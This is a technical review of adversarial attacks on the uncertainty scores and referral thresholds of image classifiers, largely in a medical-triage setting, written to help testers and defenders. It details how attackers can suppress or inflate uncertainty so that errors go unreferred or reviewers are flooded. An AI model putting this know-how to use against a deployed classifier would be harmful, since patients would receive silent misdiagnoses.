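For a patient with disease at z = 3, the clean entropy is 0.19 nats, so with τ = 0.5 the classifier correctly reports disease without referral. An attacker who wants it to report health has to lower z. After a shift of 1.614, z is 1.386 and the case enters the referral band. After a shift of 3, z is zero and entropy peaks at 0.69 nats. Any further shift changes the label, but the case still goes to a reviewer, who will probably see the disease because the altered image looks the same as the original to a person. The classifier reports health without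 referral only when the shift exceeds 4.386 and z falls below −1.386.

The threshold has increased the required shift by 46%, from 3 to 4.386. If the logits respond roughly in proportion to the pixel changes, an attack that needed two grey levels per pixel to change the label now needs about three. For any case that the classifier answers on the clean image, the threshold raises the required shift from |z| to |z| + 1.386. Because |z| is more than 1.386 in these cases, the required shift never doubles. The percentage increase is smallest for the most confident cases, and at z = 6 it is only 23%.

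Lowering τ widens the band. With τ = 0.2 nats, the band runs from about −2.93 to 2.93, and the patient at z = 3 is safe up to a shift of 5.93. But the clinic then also has to review every unaltered case in the wider band.

Borderline cases are easier targets. A patient at z = 0.5 would normally go to a reviewer, but lowering z by 1.886 is enough to produce a confident answer of "healthy". The table shows the results for 1,000 patients with disease, 900 at z = 3 and 100 at z = 0.5, if an attacker lowers every z by the same amount.

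| Shift in z | Answered correctly | Referred | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A tester who stopped at a shift of 4 would see the classifier refer 90% of the attacked cases. With a slightly stronger attack, it refers none of them and gets them all wrong.

Common attacks such as PGD keep changing the image after it crosses the decision boundary. PGD increases the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and this loss keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain of the wrong answer. The gradient is small while the classifier is confidently right, but the usual form of PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so each step is still full size. DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, so it tends to leave the image close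 to the boundary.

With more than two classes, an entropy threshold may not trigger a referral even at the point where the predicted diagnosis changes. If all the probability moves directly from one class to another, entropy never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however many other classes there are. A five-class system that refers cases with entropy above τ = 0.8 nats would not refer this case at any point during the shift.

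Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, tested seven kinds of attack on three datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. As expected, stronger attacks produced lower entropy than weaker ones such as DeepFool on all three. Errors became rarer as entropy fell on unaltered images, but under PGD the error rate stayed high even at very low entropy.

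Part of this relationship is true by definition, because they measured an attack's strength by the loss it caused. With two classes, a wrong answer with a loss of 2 must have an entropy of 0.40 nats, and one with a loss of 5 must have 0.04. The more informative finding is that most attacks were strong enough to produce low entropy.

### Mutual information as an early remedy

In 2018, mutual information looked like a way around this problem. Smith and Gal hypothesized that adversarial images lie outside the range of natural images, where a network has learned little and its dropout passes should disagree. Mutual information should also cause fewer false alarms than entropy, because ambiguity alone does not raise it. To show the difference, they blended pairs of handwritten digits. Entropy was high both for blends that still looked like plausible digits and for direct mixes of the pixels, which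 look unlike any real digit. Mutual information was high only for the pixel mixes.

They then used 20 dropout passes per image to try to detect attacks on a network that classifies images as cats or dogs. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the probability that an attacked image has a higher uncertainty score than an unattacked one, whether clean or noisy.

| Attack (ε = 5) | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
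|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Many steps (basic iterative method) | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Many steps with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.07 means that an attacked image had lower entropy than an unattacked one 93% of the time, so an entropy threshold would have referred the unattacked images first. Mutual information tended to be higher for attacked images, but its AUC of 0.73 is too low for a safeguard, and against the one-step attack it was little better than chance.

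Referring images with unusually low entropy would have detected the iterative attacks better than mutual information did. But a good classifier is usually correct when it is confident, so a clinic using this rule would review its easiest cases, and an attacker could avoid referral by stopping the attack at a moderate entropy.

To see where dropout failed, Smith and Gal trained a second network to compress images of digits into two numbers and to turn any pair of numbers into an image. They then measured the classifier's uncertainty at each point on the resulting two-dimensional map of possible images. The uncertainty was reasonable close to the real digits. Further away they found "holes" where the image was nonsense but the classifier had low uncertainty, such as a meaningless shape that it labelled as a 2 with high confidence.

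Their explanation is that dropout passes are all variations on one trained network, so they can share the same unjustified confidence. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of that confidence. They also concluded that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but in their own tests on cats and dogs, more labels changed with dropout on than with it off in all six attack settings.

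### Lower entropy in CLIP

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". They tested it on 16 image collections with PGD, CW (which uses optimisation to search for a small change) and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks). Each attack ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel value by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255).

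All three attacks lowered both accuracy and average entropy on most of the collections. Average accuracy fell from about 64% to below 6%. The paper gives conflicting figures for accuracy under attack, such as 3.46% in one place and 0.05% in another for PGD, but the attacks nearly always succeeded by any of these figures. Lu and colleagues use the result to motivate a training method that restores uncertainty under attack.

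This evidence is only indirect for medical thresholds. The only medical collection contains small images of lymph-node tissue, and CLIP's accuracy on it was 52% even without an attack, close to guessing between two classes. The results on ordinary photographs show that a change of one grey level can make a network both wrong and more confident, but they do not show how much an attack of that strength would affect a network trained on medical images.

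### Higher uncertainty in a landmine classifier

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, report the opposite. Their network sorts simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and the uncertainty score is the variance of the outputs over 100 dropout passes. They show the effect of five attacks on one image of a grenade, all of which made the network give a wrong answer.

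| Version of the image | Answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Grenade | 0.222 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | Projectile | 0.278 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Projectile | 0.434 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Projectile | 0.555 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | Landmine | 2.454 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | Landmine | 5.614 |

The scores reported under PGD are too large to be variances of probabilities, so their rise may support a threshold less strongly than it appears to. The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, and the sum over four classes is at most 0.75. The scores were probably computed from the logits, whose variance has no such limit.

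A prediction can have high variance in its logits and almost no entropy. In this network, dropout acts just before the last layer, so doubling the values that enter that layer doubles the logits and quadruples their variance. Suppose an attack gives the wrong class an average logit lead of 20 over its nearest rival, with a variance of 5.6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. Nearly every pass then has a lead above 10, where the entropy of a two-class prediction is below about 0.0005 nats. The reported variance would be high, but an entropy threshold would accept the answer.

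A threshold on the variance itself might catch the PGD attacks, but one image is too little evidence to set it. The FGSM errors are harder to separate from ordinary images. One noisy training image had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than all three. Lekhak and colleagues note that the network classified some noisy images correctly despite high uncertainty. They present the study as a proof of concept and warn that uncertainty may not rise under every kind of attack.

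### How much of the disagreement comes from attack strength

Attack strength explains the direction well when the network and the score stay the same, but it does not explain the difference between these two studies. If the landmine images have pixel values from 0 to 1, the PGD attacks changed each pixel by up to five or eight grey levels, compared with one for CLIP. If only strength mattered, the landmine classifier should have been more confident than CLIP. The different scores are a more likely explanation, since Lu and colleagues measured entropy and Lekhak and colleagues measured variance.

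The training method also changes how far an attack of a given size moves the logits. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, attacked several networks with FGSM. The ordinary and dropout networks stayed confident when they were wrong, while a network trained to output amounts of evidence had high entropy on its errors. Mahin and Li later used this evidential approach for skin lesions. FGSM takes only one step, so the result does not show that the evidential network would stay uncertain under a stronger attack.

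In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network in the usual way and another by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Under 250 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 5% accuracy and made confident errors. The reinforcement-learning network kept 56% accuracy, and its predictions had higher entropy even when they were wrong.

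But its apparent robustness came mainly from gradients that were small and kept changing direction, so PGD made little progress. When Zou and colleagues computed the attack on the ordinary network and tested this network on the altered images, its accuracy fell to 8%. Part of AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 17%, about the same as the ordinary network's. High entropy under PGD can therefore mean that the attack got stuck near the decision boundary, not that entropy flags the network's errors. Before relying on high entropy, a tester should also try attacks computed on a substitute network.

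How an attack changes entropy also depends on the clean image's entropy. In the two-class example, a shift of 6 moves a borderline case from z = 0.5 to −5.5, which lowers its entropy from 0.66 to 0.03 nats. The same shift moves a confident case from z = 5 to −1, which raises its entropy from 0.04 to 0.58 nats. CLIP was wrong on about a third of the clean images, so many of them may have started with high entropy, which an attack could easily lower. Entropy has little room to fall if a classifier is already almost certain about the clean images.

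Comparing average entropy before and after an attack can therefore mislead in both directions. If a shift of 8 takes the confident case from z = 5 to −3, the answer becomes wrong and its entropy rises more than fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.19 nats, but stays well below τ = 0.5. A study could correctly report that the attack raised uncertainty even though the threshold flagged none of the wrong answers.

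A more useful test measures the share of wrong answers below the clinic's own τ at each attack strength, and continues until extra steps or larger pixel changes no longer increase that share. For the 1,000 patients with disease, the share would be 10% at a shift of 4 and 100% at a shift of 5. Even this test may make the threshold look too reliable, because its attacks are designed only to produce a wrong label. An attacker who knows about the threshold can also target the uncertainty score.

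## Testing with attacks that aim at the uncertainty score

An attacker can lower the uncertainty score of a wrong prediction so that the error isn't flagged, or raise the score of a correct one so that it is referred needlessly. Enough needless referrals will overload the reviewers.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, express both goals in one formula. If U is the uncertainty score, x the image and δ the change to it, the attacker looks for the δ, no larger than ε, that minimises

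γ · U(x + δ)

The attack lowers the uncertainty when γ = 1 and raises it when γ = −1. The attacker does not need to know the correct diagnosis, because it does not appear in the formula.

Some earlier attacks lowered the uncertainty and changed the label at the same time. According to Ledda and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues built a detector in 2017 that used the variance over dropout passes. It caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly rejected 1% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that changed the label and kept the variance below the detector's cut-off. It succeeded 98% of the time but needed unusually large changes to the images.

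An attack that leaves the label alone can get by with much less. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, give an objective for each direction. With k as the predicted class, which has to stay the same, the attacker minimises one of these:

- to make the classifier less confident: p_k − (the largest other probability)
- to make it more confident: 1 − p_k

For the mole with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the first quantity is 0.82. The attack pushes it towards zero, where "harmless mole" is only just ahead of another class. Obadinma and colleagues also combine the two directions. One combination raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones. Another gives every image a random target confidence, which looks more natural and doesn't require knowing the right answers. On everyday objects and traffic signs, their attacks severely distorted confidence without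 changing any predicted labels.

The effect on a clinic depends on which scores the attacker moves. The classifier described earlier gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and refers 200, including 70 of the errors. The table is based on the assumptions that each attack moves every score it targets across τ and that the random attack leaves the number of referrals at 200.

| Attack | Answered | Referred | Silent errors | Selective risk |
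|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 30 | 3.75% |
| Raise every score | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Lower every score | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Make scores random | 800 | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| Lower the 70 referred errors | 870 | 130 | 100 | 11.5% |
| Lower those 70 and raise 70 correct answers | 800 | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |

A clinic that counts its referrals would notice an attack that raised or lowered every score, but not the one in the last row, because the classifier still refers 200 cases and has 90% accuracy. Under that attack, all 200 referred cases are ones the classifier got right, so its automatic answers are wrong more often than they would be with no referral.

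### Reversing the ranking without changing a diagnosis

Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to attack the ranking in this way. Their attack computes how the confidence in the predicted label changes with each pixel. It then alters the image slightly to lower the confidence if the prediction is right, or to raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the alteration would change the label, the attack tries a smaller one, and if none is small enough, it leaves the image alone. The predicted labels therefore never change, so monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

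They tested the attack on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows results for EfficientNet, whose accuracy was 77.67% in every row. For the black-box attacks, they computed the changes on ten other networks and used only the target's predicted labels.

| Attack | Maximum change per pixel (grey levels) | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.1 |
| Black-box | 0.13 | 78.8 |
| Black-box | 1.3 | 185.1 |
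| Black-box | 13 | 300.9 |
| White-box | 0.013 | 81.0 |
| White-box | 0.13 | 291.5 |
| White-box | 1.3 | 553.3 |

An AURC of 69.1 on this scale means an average selective risk of 6.9%. Because the network is wrong 22.3% of the time, a random uncertainty score would give an AURC of about 223. The strongest black-box attack therefore made the score worse than random. If every error ranked as more certain than every correct answer, the AURC would be about 558, so the strongest white-box attack reversed the ranking almost completely. If someone had accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions under that attack, almost all of them would have been wrong.

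The attack was just as effective against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns which images to accept. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, with a selective risk (the error rate among accepted images) of 0.67%. A white-box attack of at most 1.3 grey levels raised the risk to 8.29%. On the 10,000-image test set, that meant an increase from about 52 errors among the accepted images to about 645. The network made about 646 errors in total, so under attack it accepted nearly all the images it misclassified.

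In these results, the share of accepted images is fixed and the threshold varies. The same attack would be easier to notice with a fixed τ. The network classifies more than three quarters of the ImageNet photographs correctly, and the attack lowers its confidence in most of those answers, so referrals would probably rise sharply. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to alter only a few images or balance lowered confidence on some images with raised confidence on others, as in the last row of the earlier table.

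### Why small changes are enough

An attack on the uncertainty ranking only has to change which cases look more certain than others, so it can succeed with shifts too small to push a case across the decision boundary and change its label. Suppose a two-class classifier with its boundary at z = 0 is right about one patient at z = 3 and wrong about another at z = 0.5. Changing the first patient's diagnosis takes a shift of more than 3. But lowering the first z by 1.3 and raising the second by 1.3 gives 1.7 and 1.8, so the error now looks more certain than the correct answer.

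The result is similar with a fixed threshold of τ = 0.5 nats. The error at 0.5 is no longer referred after a shift of only 0.886. The correct answer at 3 is referred after a shift of 1.614, much less than the 4.386 needed to make the classifier confidently wrong.

An attack on the uncertainty ranking does damage even if it only partly succeeds. The damage starts as soon as one wrong answer ranks as more certain than a correct one, and it grows with each further pair the attack reverses. An attack on the label that stops just short of the decision boundary fails, because the diagnosis doesn't change.

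The smallest changes in these experiments may be hard to achieve in practice. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so saving the image would normally erase a change of 0.13 of a level. Many X-ray and CT files store finer steps, which could preserve it.

Against some networks, changes of at most 1.3 grey levels raised the selective risk at high coverage more than changes of up to 13 did. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a single large step can overshoot. A tester who tries only the largest allowed change could therefore underestimate the risk at the coverage the clinic uses.

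### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles resisted these attacks somewhat better than single networks did. The table shows AURC × 1000 for white-box attacks on ResNet50 (another standard ImageNet network) and on ResNet50 ensembles.

| Networks | No attack | Up to 0.13 grey levels | Up to 1.3 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
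| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

Larger ensembles did better under the weaker attack, probably because an attacker has to find one change that moves the average of all the networks, and a change that works on one network may work less well on another. Under the stronger attack, the ranking was almost completely reversed even with ten networks.

Ledda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, finding ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared. They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, changing pixels in CIFAR-10 images by up to eight grey levels. The variance between an ensemble's five networks fell to about one millionth, while that between dropout passes fell only to about one ten-thousandth.

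Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks and measured the ranking of the scores, while Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles mainly with dropout and measured how far the scores fell. A clinic needs both measurements because scores can fall below a fixed τ without changing their order, as with the high-contrast camera.

Ledda and colleagues also tested the ranking on a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 images from classes the networks had not learned. They altered only the unfamiliar images. As the changes grew, the familiar images began to have higher uncertainty scores than the unfamiliar ones and were rejected first, so a reviewer would have received the wrong group.

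Dropout offered only slight protection in Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests. On the VGG16 network, the strongest attack raised AURC × 1000 from 80.5 to 298.2 with the ordinary softmax score, and from 86.1 to 261.1 with the entropy of 30 dropout passes. In white-box tests, the most harmful attack often targeted the softmax score of a single pass without dropout rather than the entropy. On MobileNetV2, this indirect attack raised AURC × 1000 to 622.9, compared with 587.6 for an attack on the entropy itself. Testers who attack only the score the clinic uses may therefore miss the worst case.

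### What the attacker has to know

To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness for large-scale attacks, but point out that the attacker could make good guesses using an accurate second model.

The attacker's guesses don't have to be very accurate to do great damage. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 80% of the wrong predictions and 80% of the right ones, then sets the scores so that the classifier answers the cases the attacker thinks are wrong and refers the rest. In the 1,000 cases, the classifier answers 80 of its 100 errors and 180 of its 900 correct predictions, so about 31% of the automatic answers are wrong. It also refers the other 740 cases, which would reveal the attack.

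Some attackers don't need to know the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt and raises the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan. Similarly, a dermatologist paid for each operation could raise a classifier's confidence whenever it recommends surgery. The dermatologist has also examined the patient and may know better than the classifier whether its answer is right, so needing true labels seems to hinder insiders less than outsiders.

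### Attacks on Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and averages its predictions over that distribution. This ought to give a better account of what the network doesn't know. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested whether an attacker could still control the predictive entropy. Their attack minimises

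‖average class probabilities for the altered image − target probabilities‖²

To raise entropy, the target gives every class the same probability. To lower it, the target gives one class all the probability.

Researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and used images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the network's predictions had low entropy for digits and higher entropy for letters, so a threshold could separate the two. They then altered the images, raising the entropy for digits and lowering it for letters. They limited the total change to each image to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which is about five grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

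Raising the entropy of familiar images was easier than lowering the entropy of unfamiliar ones, but at this limit the difference in entropy between the two groups had almost disappeared. The researchers also simulated a threshold by keeping only the lowest-entropy images from an equal mix of digits and letters. The attack sharply reduced accuracy on these images, whatever share the researchers kept.

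The number of classes may explain part of the difference. An attacker can raise entropy above 0.5 nats by bringing one rival class within 1.386 logits of the leading class, when the other classes have negligible probability. But lowering entropy from a ten-way tie to 0.5 nats requires giving one class a lead of about 4.5 logits over all nine others. In a two-class medical task, lowering it from a tie to 0.5 nats takes a lead of only 1.386 logits, so silent errors may be easier to create there than the results on digits and letters suggest.

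Keeping a model's design and training data secret may not protect it much. In a separate test on predicting wine quality, attacks aimed at the average prediction worked about as well when the attacker did not know the network's design. When the attacker had only a third of the training data, the attacks were less accurate but still had a large effect.

The same three researchers compared attacks on entropy with attacks on the label in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025). With larger changes to the inputs, a PGD attack on the label reduced an undefended network's accuracy on digits from 96% to 6%. Accuracy was still 89% under an attack of the same size designed only to raise entropy. An attack on entropy can therefore disturb referral decisions with little effect on accuracy, even if it does nothing to preserve the labels.

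### Sending a case to a chosen expert

Some systems learn who should handle each case instead of comparing a score with a threshold. In two-stage learning to defer, engineers first train or choose a classifier and several experts, then train a router that sends each case to one of them. An attacker who controls the router can decide whether a person sees a case and which person does.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, describe two such attacks. Let s_j be the probability that the router gives to agent j, and let w_j be the combined cost of all the other agents, which is greatest when j is the best choice. In the usual logistic version, an attacker who simply wants bad routing looks for the altered image that maximises

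−Σ w_j ln s_j

An attacker who wants the case to go to a particular expert t minimises −ln s_t instead. If the system pays specialists by the case, one of them could make money by having an accomplice send them extra patients.

The researchers tested both attacks on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of them much weaker than the others. They assumed that an attack changes only the routing, not the agents' answers. The table shows the whole system's accuracy with an ordinary router and with SARD, their proposed defence.

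| Attack | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Towards any poor choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the ordinary router, the damage depended heavily on who received the cases. A hospital might see a normal number of referrals even though the wrong specialist handled most of them.

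SARD trains the router with an additional penalty on how much an attack can change the gaps between the agents' scores:

training loss = ordinary loss + ν · (largest change in the gaps within the ε-ball)

A larger ν makes the router more stable but can reduce its accuracy on unaltered cases. Here SARD lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points without an attack, and the general attack lowered it by another 17. SARD did better at finding objects in photographs. Under the general attack, the ordinary system's score fell from 44.4 to 9.7, while SARD's fell only from 43.9 to 39.0.

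The researchers also prove a guarantee, called consistency, about the worst-case cost of routing under attack. If the sets of possible classifiers and routers are broad enough, the logistic version says that

excess worst-case cost ≤ excess cost of the classifier + ln 2 · (excess training loss of the router)

Each excess is the amount above the best achievable value. If the classifier's excess is 0.02 and the router's is 0.05, the system's worst-case loss is within about 0.055 of the best possible. The guarantee justifies the training method, but the best possible loss may be high, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that any particular patient's case will go to the right expert.

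### Testing a threshold in both directions

A tester can measure how far an attacker can move each score without choosing a motive in advance. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call this range the uncertainty span. They compute the lowest entropy, U↓, and the highest entropy, U↑, that an attack can reach for each image within the ε-ball. If the tester also keeps the predicted labels fixed, these limits lead to two counts for a given τ:

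- possible silent errors: wrong predictions with U↓ at or below τ
- possible needless referrals: correct predictions with U↑ above τ

Suppose a wrong prediction has an entropy of 0.8 nats and an attack can lower it to 0.4. With τ = 0.5, the clean image goes to a reviewer, but the case counts as a possible silent error because the attacked image would not. The average span alone doesn't show which cases can cross the threshold.

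Ledda and colleagues measured the span for 15 CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images to make them more robust. With changes of up to eight grey levels, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats for 14 of them. The other network had a span of only 0.15 nats, but they mark that result as unreliable because the network's design can make gradient-based attacks less effective. Any measured span may be an underestimate, since a better attack could move the score further.

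A good result against attacks on the label cannot replace testing with attacks on the uncertainty score. Sournac and colleagues warn that higher accuracy under attack can come with a worse ranking of uncertainty.

None of these studies attacked the uncertainty score of a medical classifier. They used everyday photographs, traffic signs, digits, letters, clothing, and data on wine, buildings and house prices. They mention hospitals only in examples, such as an attacker who raises the uncertainty of patients' data so that doctors order unnecessary tests. The direct medical evidence comes from attacks meant to change the predicted label, like those of Finlayson and colleagues. Those results show that small input changes can greatly alter a medical classifier's confidence, but not how well an attacker could reorder its cases by uncertainty while keeping every diagnosis the same.

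The closest test to a medical one may be the 2023 attack by Ledda and colleagues on a network that outlines objects in everyday photographs. The network was most uncertain around the edges of objects and where it had missed an object. The attack pushed its prediction for every pixel towards "background", which lowered the uncertainty across the whole image and changed the outline. On a tumour scan, the same attack could make the network outline nothing and give a low uncertainty score, as heavy blur might, so the scan would not be referred. But the researchers show only two example images, so a hospital would have to test its own network to find out how often this happens.

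## Training a classifier whose uncertainty survives attack

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by attacking it while it learns. For each batch of training images, engineers use a few steps of PGD to find altered versions that raise the loss, then adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on those versions. In effect, they look for the weights that minimise

average over training images of (the largest loss within the ε-ball)

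The method reduces the share of images whose label an attacker can change. But a referral threshold also depends on how certain the classifier is about one case relative to another, which the formula does not include.

### Why the label can survive and the ranking fail

Suppose adversarial training has limited an attack to shifting z, the disease logit minus the other logit, by at most 2. Two patients have the disease. On the clean images, the first has z = 3, so the classifier is right, and the second has z = −0.5, so it is wrong. The entropy is 0.19 nats for the first patient and 0.66 for the second, so with a threshold of τ = 0.5 the classifier answers the first case and refers the second.

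An attack on the label lowers both values, to 1 and −2.5. The classifier still gets one patient right and the other wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the correct answer now has an entropy of 0.58 nats and the error 0.27, so a reviewer sees the patient the classifier got right instead of the one it got wrong. This happens even if the attacker doesn't target the uncertainty score, because an attack on the label pushes correct answers towards the decision boundary and errors away from it.

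The training loss penalises a confident error more than a less confident one, but a network can also lower its average loss by improving its predictions on cases that don't affect the ranking.

### Six robust training methods compared

In a July 2026 benchmark, Sournac and colleagues measured how often this matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six earlier methods, using the same network design and training budget throughout, and repeated each run from three random starting points. They also tried four kinds of data augmentation (random edits to the training images). The main test was AutoAttack with changes of up to eight grey levels (ε = 8/255).

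The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the larger of two network designs and one kind of augmentation. The simplest method is plain adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty on the difference between predictions for clean and attacked images, and IKL-AT uses a modified form of that penalty. TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of image features. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. IKL-AT includes AWP, and two other methods are plain adversarial training with AWP and TRADES with AWP. The last row is Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT).

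| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUROC under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.4% | 52.1% | 0.971 | 12.2% |
| Plain with AWP | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.955 | 12.3% |
| TRADES | 85.6% | 53.3% | 0.938 | 12.5% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.4% | 56.4% | 0.932 | 11.2% |
| IKL-AT | 82.7% | 55.9% | 0.903 | 12.1% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 87.0% | 51.8% | 0.941 | 13.1% |
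| EV-AT | 87.4% | 56.5% | 0.961 | 10.4% |

Plain adversarial training had nearly the lowest accuracy under attack, but its uncertainty scores were the best at ranking errors above correct predictions. IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images was 3.8 percentage points higher, but its ranking was so much worse that the two methods had almost the same AUGRC. Across all settings, robust accuracy correlated only weakly with uncertainty quality.

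This severely reduces coverage. Using another kind of augmentation, Sournac and colleagues found that, at a selective risk of 5%, TRADES with AWP could answer 26% of attacked images, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. With a perfect ranking and the same accuracies, the networks could have answered between 53% and 58%. Out of 1,000 attacked images, TRADES with AWP would answer 260, 13 of them wrongly, and refer 740, more than a third of which it had classified correctly.

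Sournac and colleagues conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers under attack, but their own AUROC values seem inconsistent with that. The values under attack are all above 0.90 in the table, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 on clean images. This is probably because the standard AutoAttack software returns the original image when it fails to change the label, so the correct answers keep their clean confidence and only the errors come from altered images.

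PGD alters every image, as in the example with two patients, and damages the ranking by uncertainty more than AutoAttack does. Under 100 steps of PGD, IKL-AT kept about 60% accuracy, compared with 56% under AutoAttack, but its AUGRC was worse, at 14.1%. Tests of a threshold should include an attack that also alters the images it fails to misclassify.

Low accuracy explains most of the AUGRC under AutoAttack. A classifier that gets 56.4% of images right would have an AUGRC of 9.5% even with a perfect uncertainty ranking, and TRADES with AWP had 11.2%. A better uncertainty score could have lowered it by at most 1.7 percentage points.

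### Aligning the evidence

EV-AT tries to improve accuracy and ranking together. As in Mahin and Li's skin-lesion network, the output for each class is an amount of evidence. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The average probabilities are

p = α / S, where S is the sum of the α values

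With evidence of 44, 3 and 0 for harmless mole, atypical mole and melanoma, the α values are 45, 4 and 1, and S is 50. The average probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same as for the mole in the earlier softmax example, so the entropy is again 0.375 nats. The total S adds information that softmax discards, because it limits the standard deviation of each class probability to at most 0.07 when S is 50 and 0.20 when S is 5.

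Training on a clean image rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. The attack then looks for the change to the image that most distorts the evidence. PGD starts from a random point in the ε-ball and takes steps that increase

D(ln α, ln α′)

where α′ belongs to the altered image and D measures how far apart the two sets of values are. The attack ignores the diagnosis. Finally, engineers adjust the weights to minimise

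clean loss + β · D(ln α, ln α′)

so the network learns to produce nearly the same evidence for the clean and the attacked image. A larger β gives more weight to this alignment.

The logarithm matters because the same change in α can have a small or large effect on the class probabilities. Adding 10 to the mole's largest α value raises the probability of "harmless mole" from 0.90 to 0.92. Adding 10 to the melanoma value instead raises the probability of melanoma from 0.02 to 0.18. The logarithms change by 0.2 and 2.4, so the alignment penalises the second change far more. Keeping the logarithms steady also keeps the class probabilities steady, which keeps the entropy steady by the continuity bound described earlier.

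Alignment preserves the clean image's uncertainty score even if that score is inaccurate. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the clean image, giving the attacked image the same evidence means the uncertainty threshold will still miss the error.

### What the evidential method gained

TRADES with AWP had the best overall balance of the earlier methods, so it is the fairest comparison for EV-AT. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and the four kinds of augmentation, EV-AT raised accuracy from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered AUGRC from 7.68% to 6.52%, or about 12 fewer silent errors per 1,000 images, averaged over thresholds. EV-AT also had the lowest AUGRC on images with ordinary noise, blur and similar damage, with all four kinds of augmentation.

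EV-AT's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT had a lower AUGRC than EV-AT and classified more attacked images correctly (30.8% versus 27.8%). With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a slightly lower AUGRC than EV-AT under two of the four kinds of augmentation.

Sournac and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives averages over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack, with the same augmentation as in the coverage test.

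| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 6.67% |
| Ordinary attack on the label during training | 71.3% | 6.38% |
| Ordinary loss on clean images | 69.6% | 7.88% |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5% | 8.21% |
| Alignment of α instead of ln α | 67.3% | 10.26% |
| Alignment of the average probabilities | 64.6% | 10.43% |
| No alignment | 20.1% | 37.67% |

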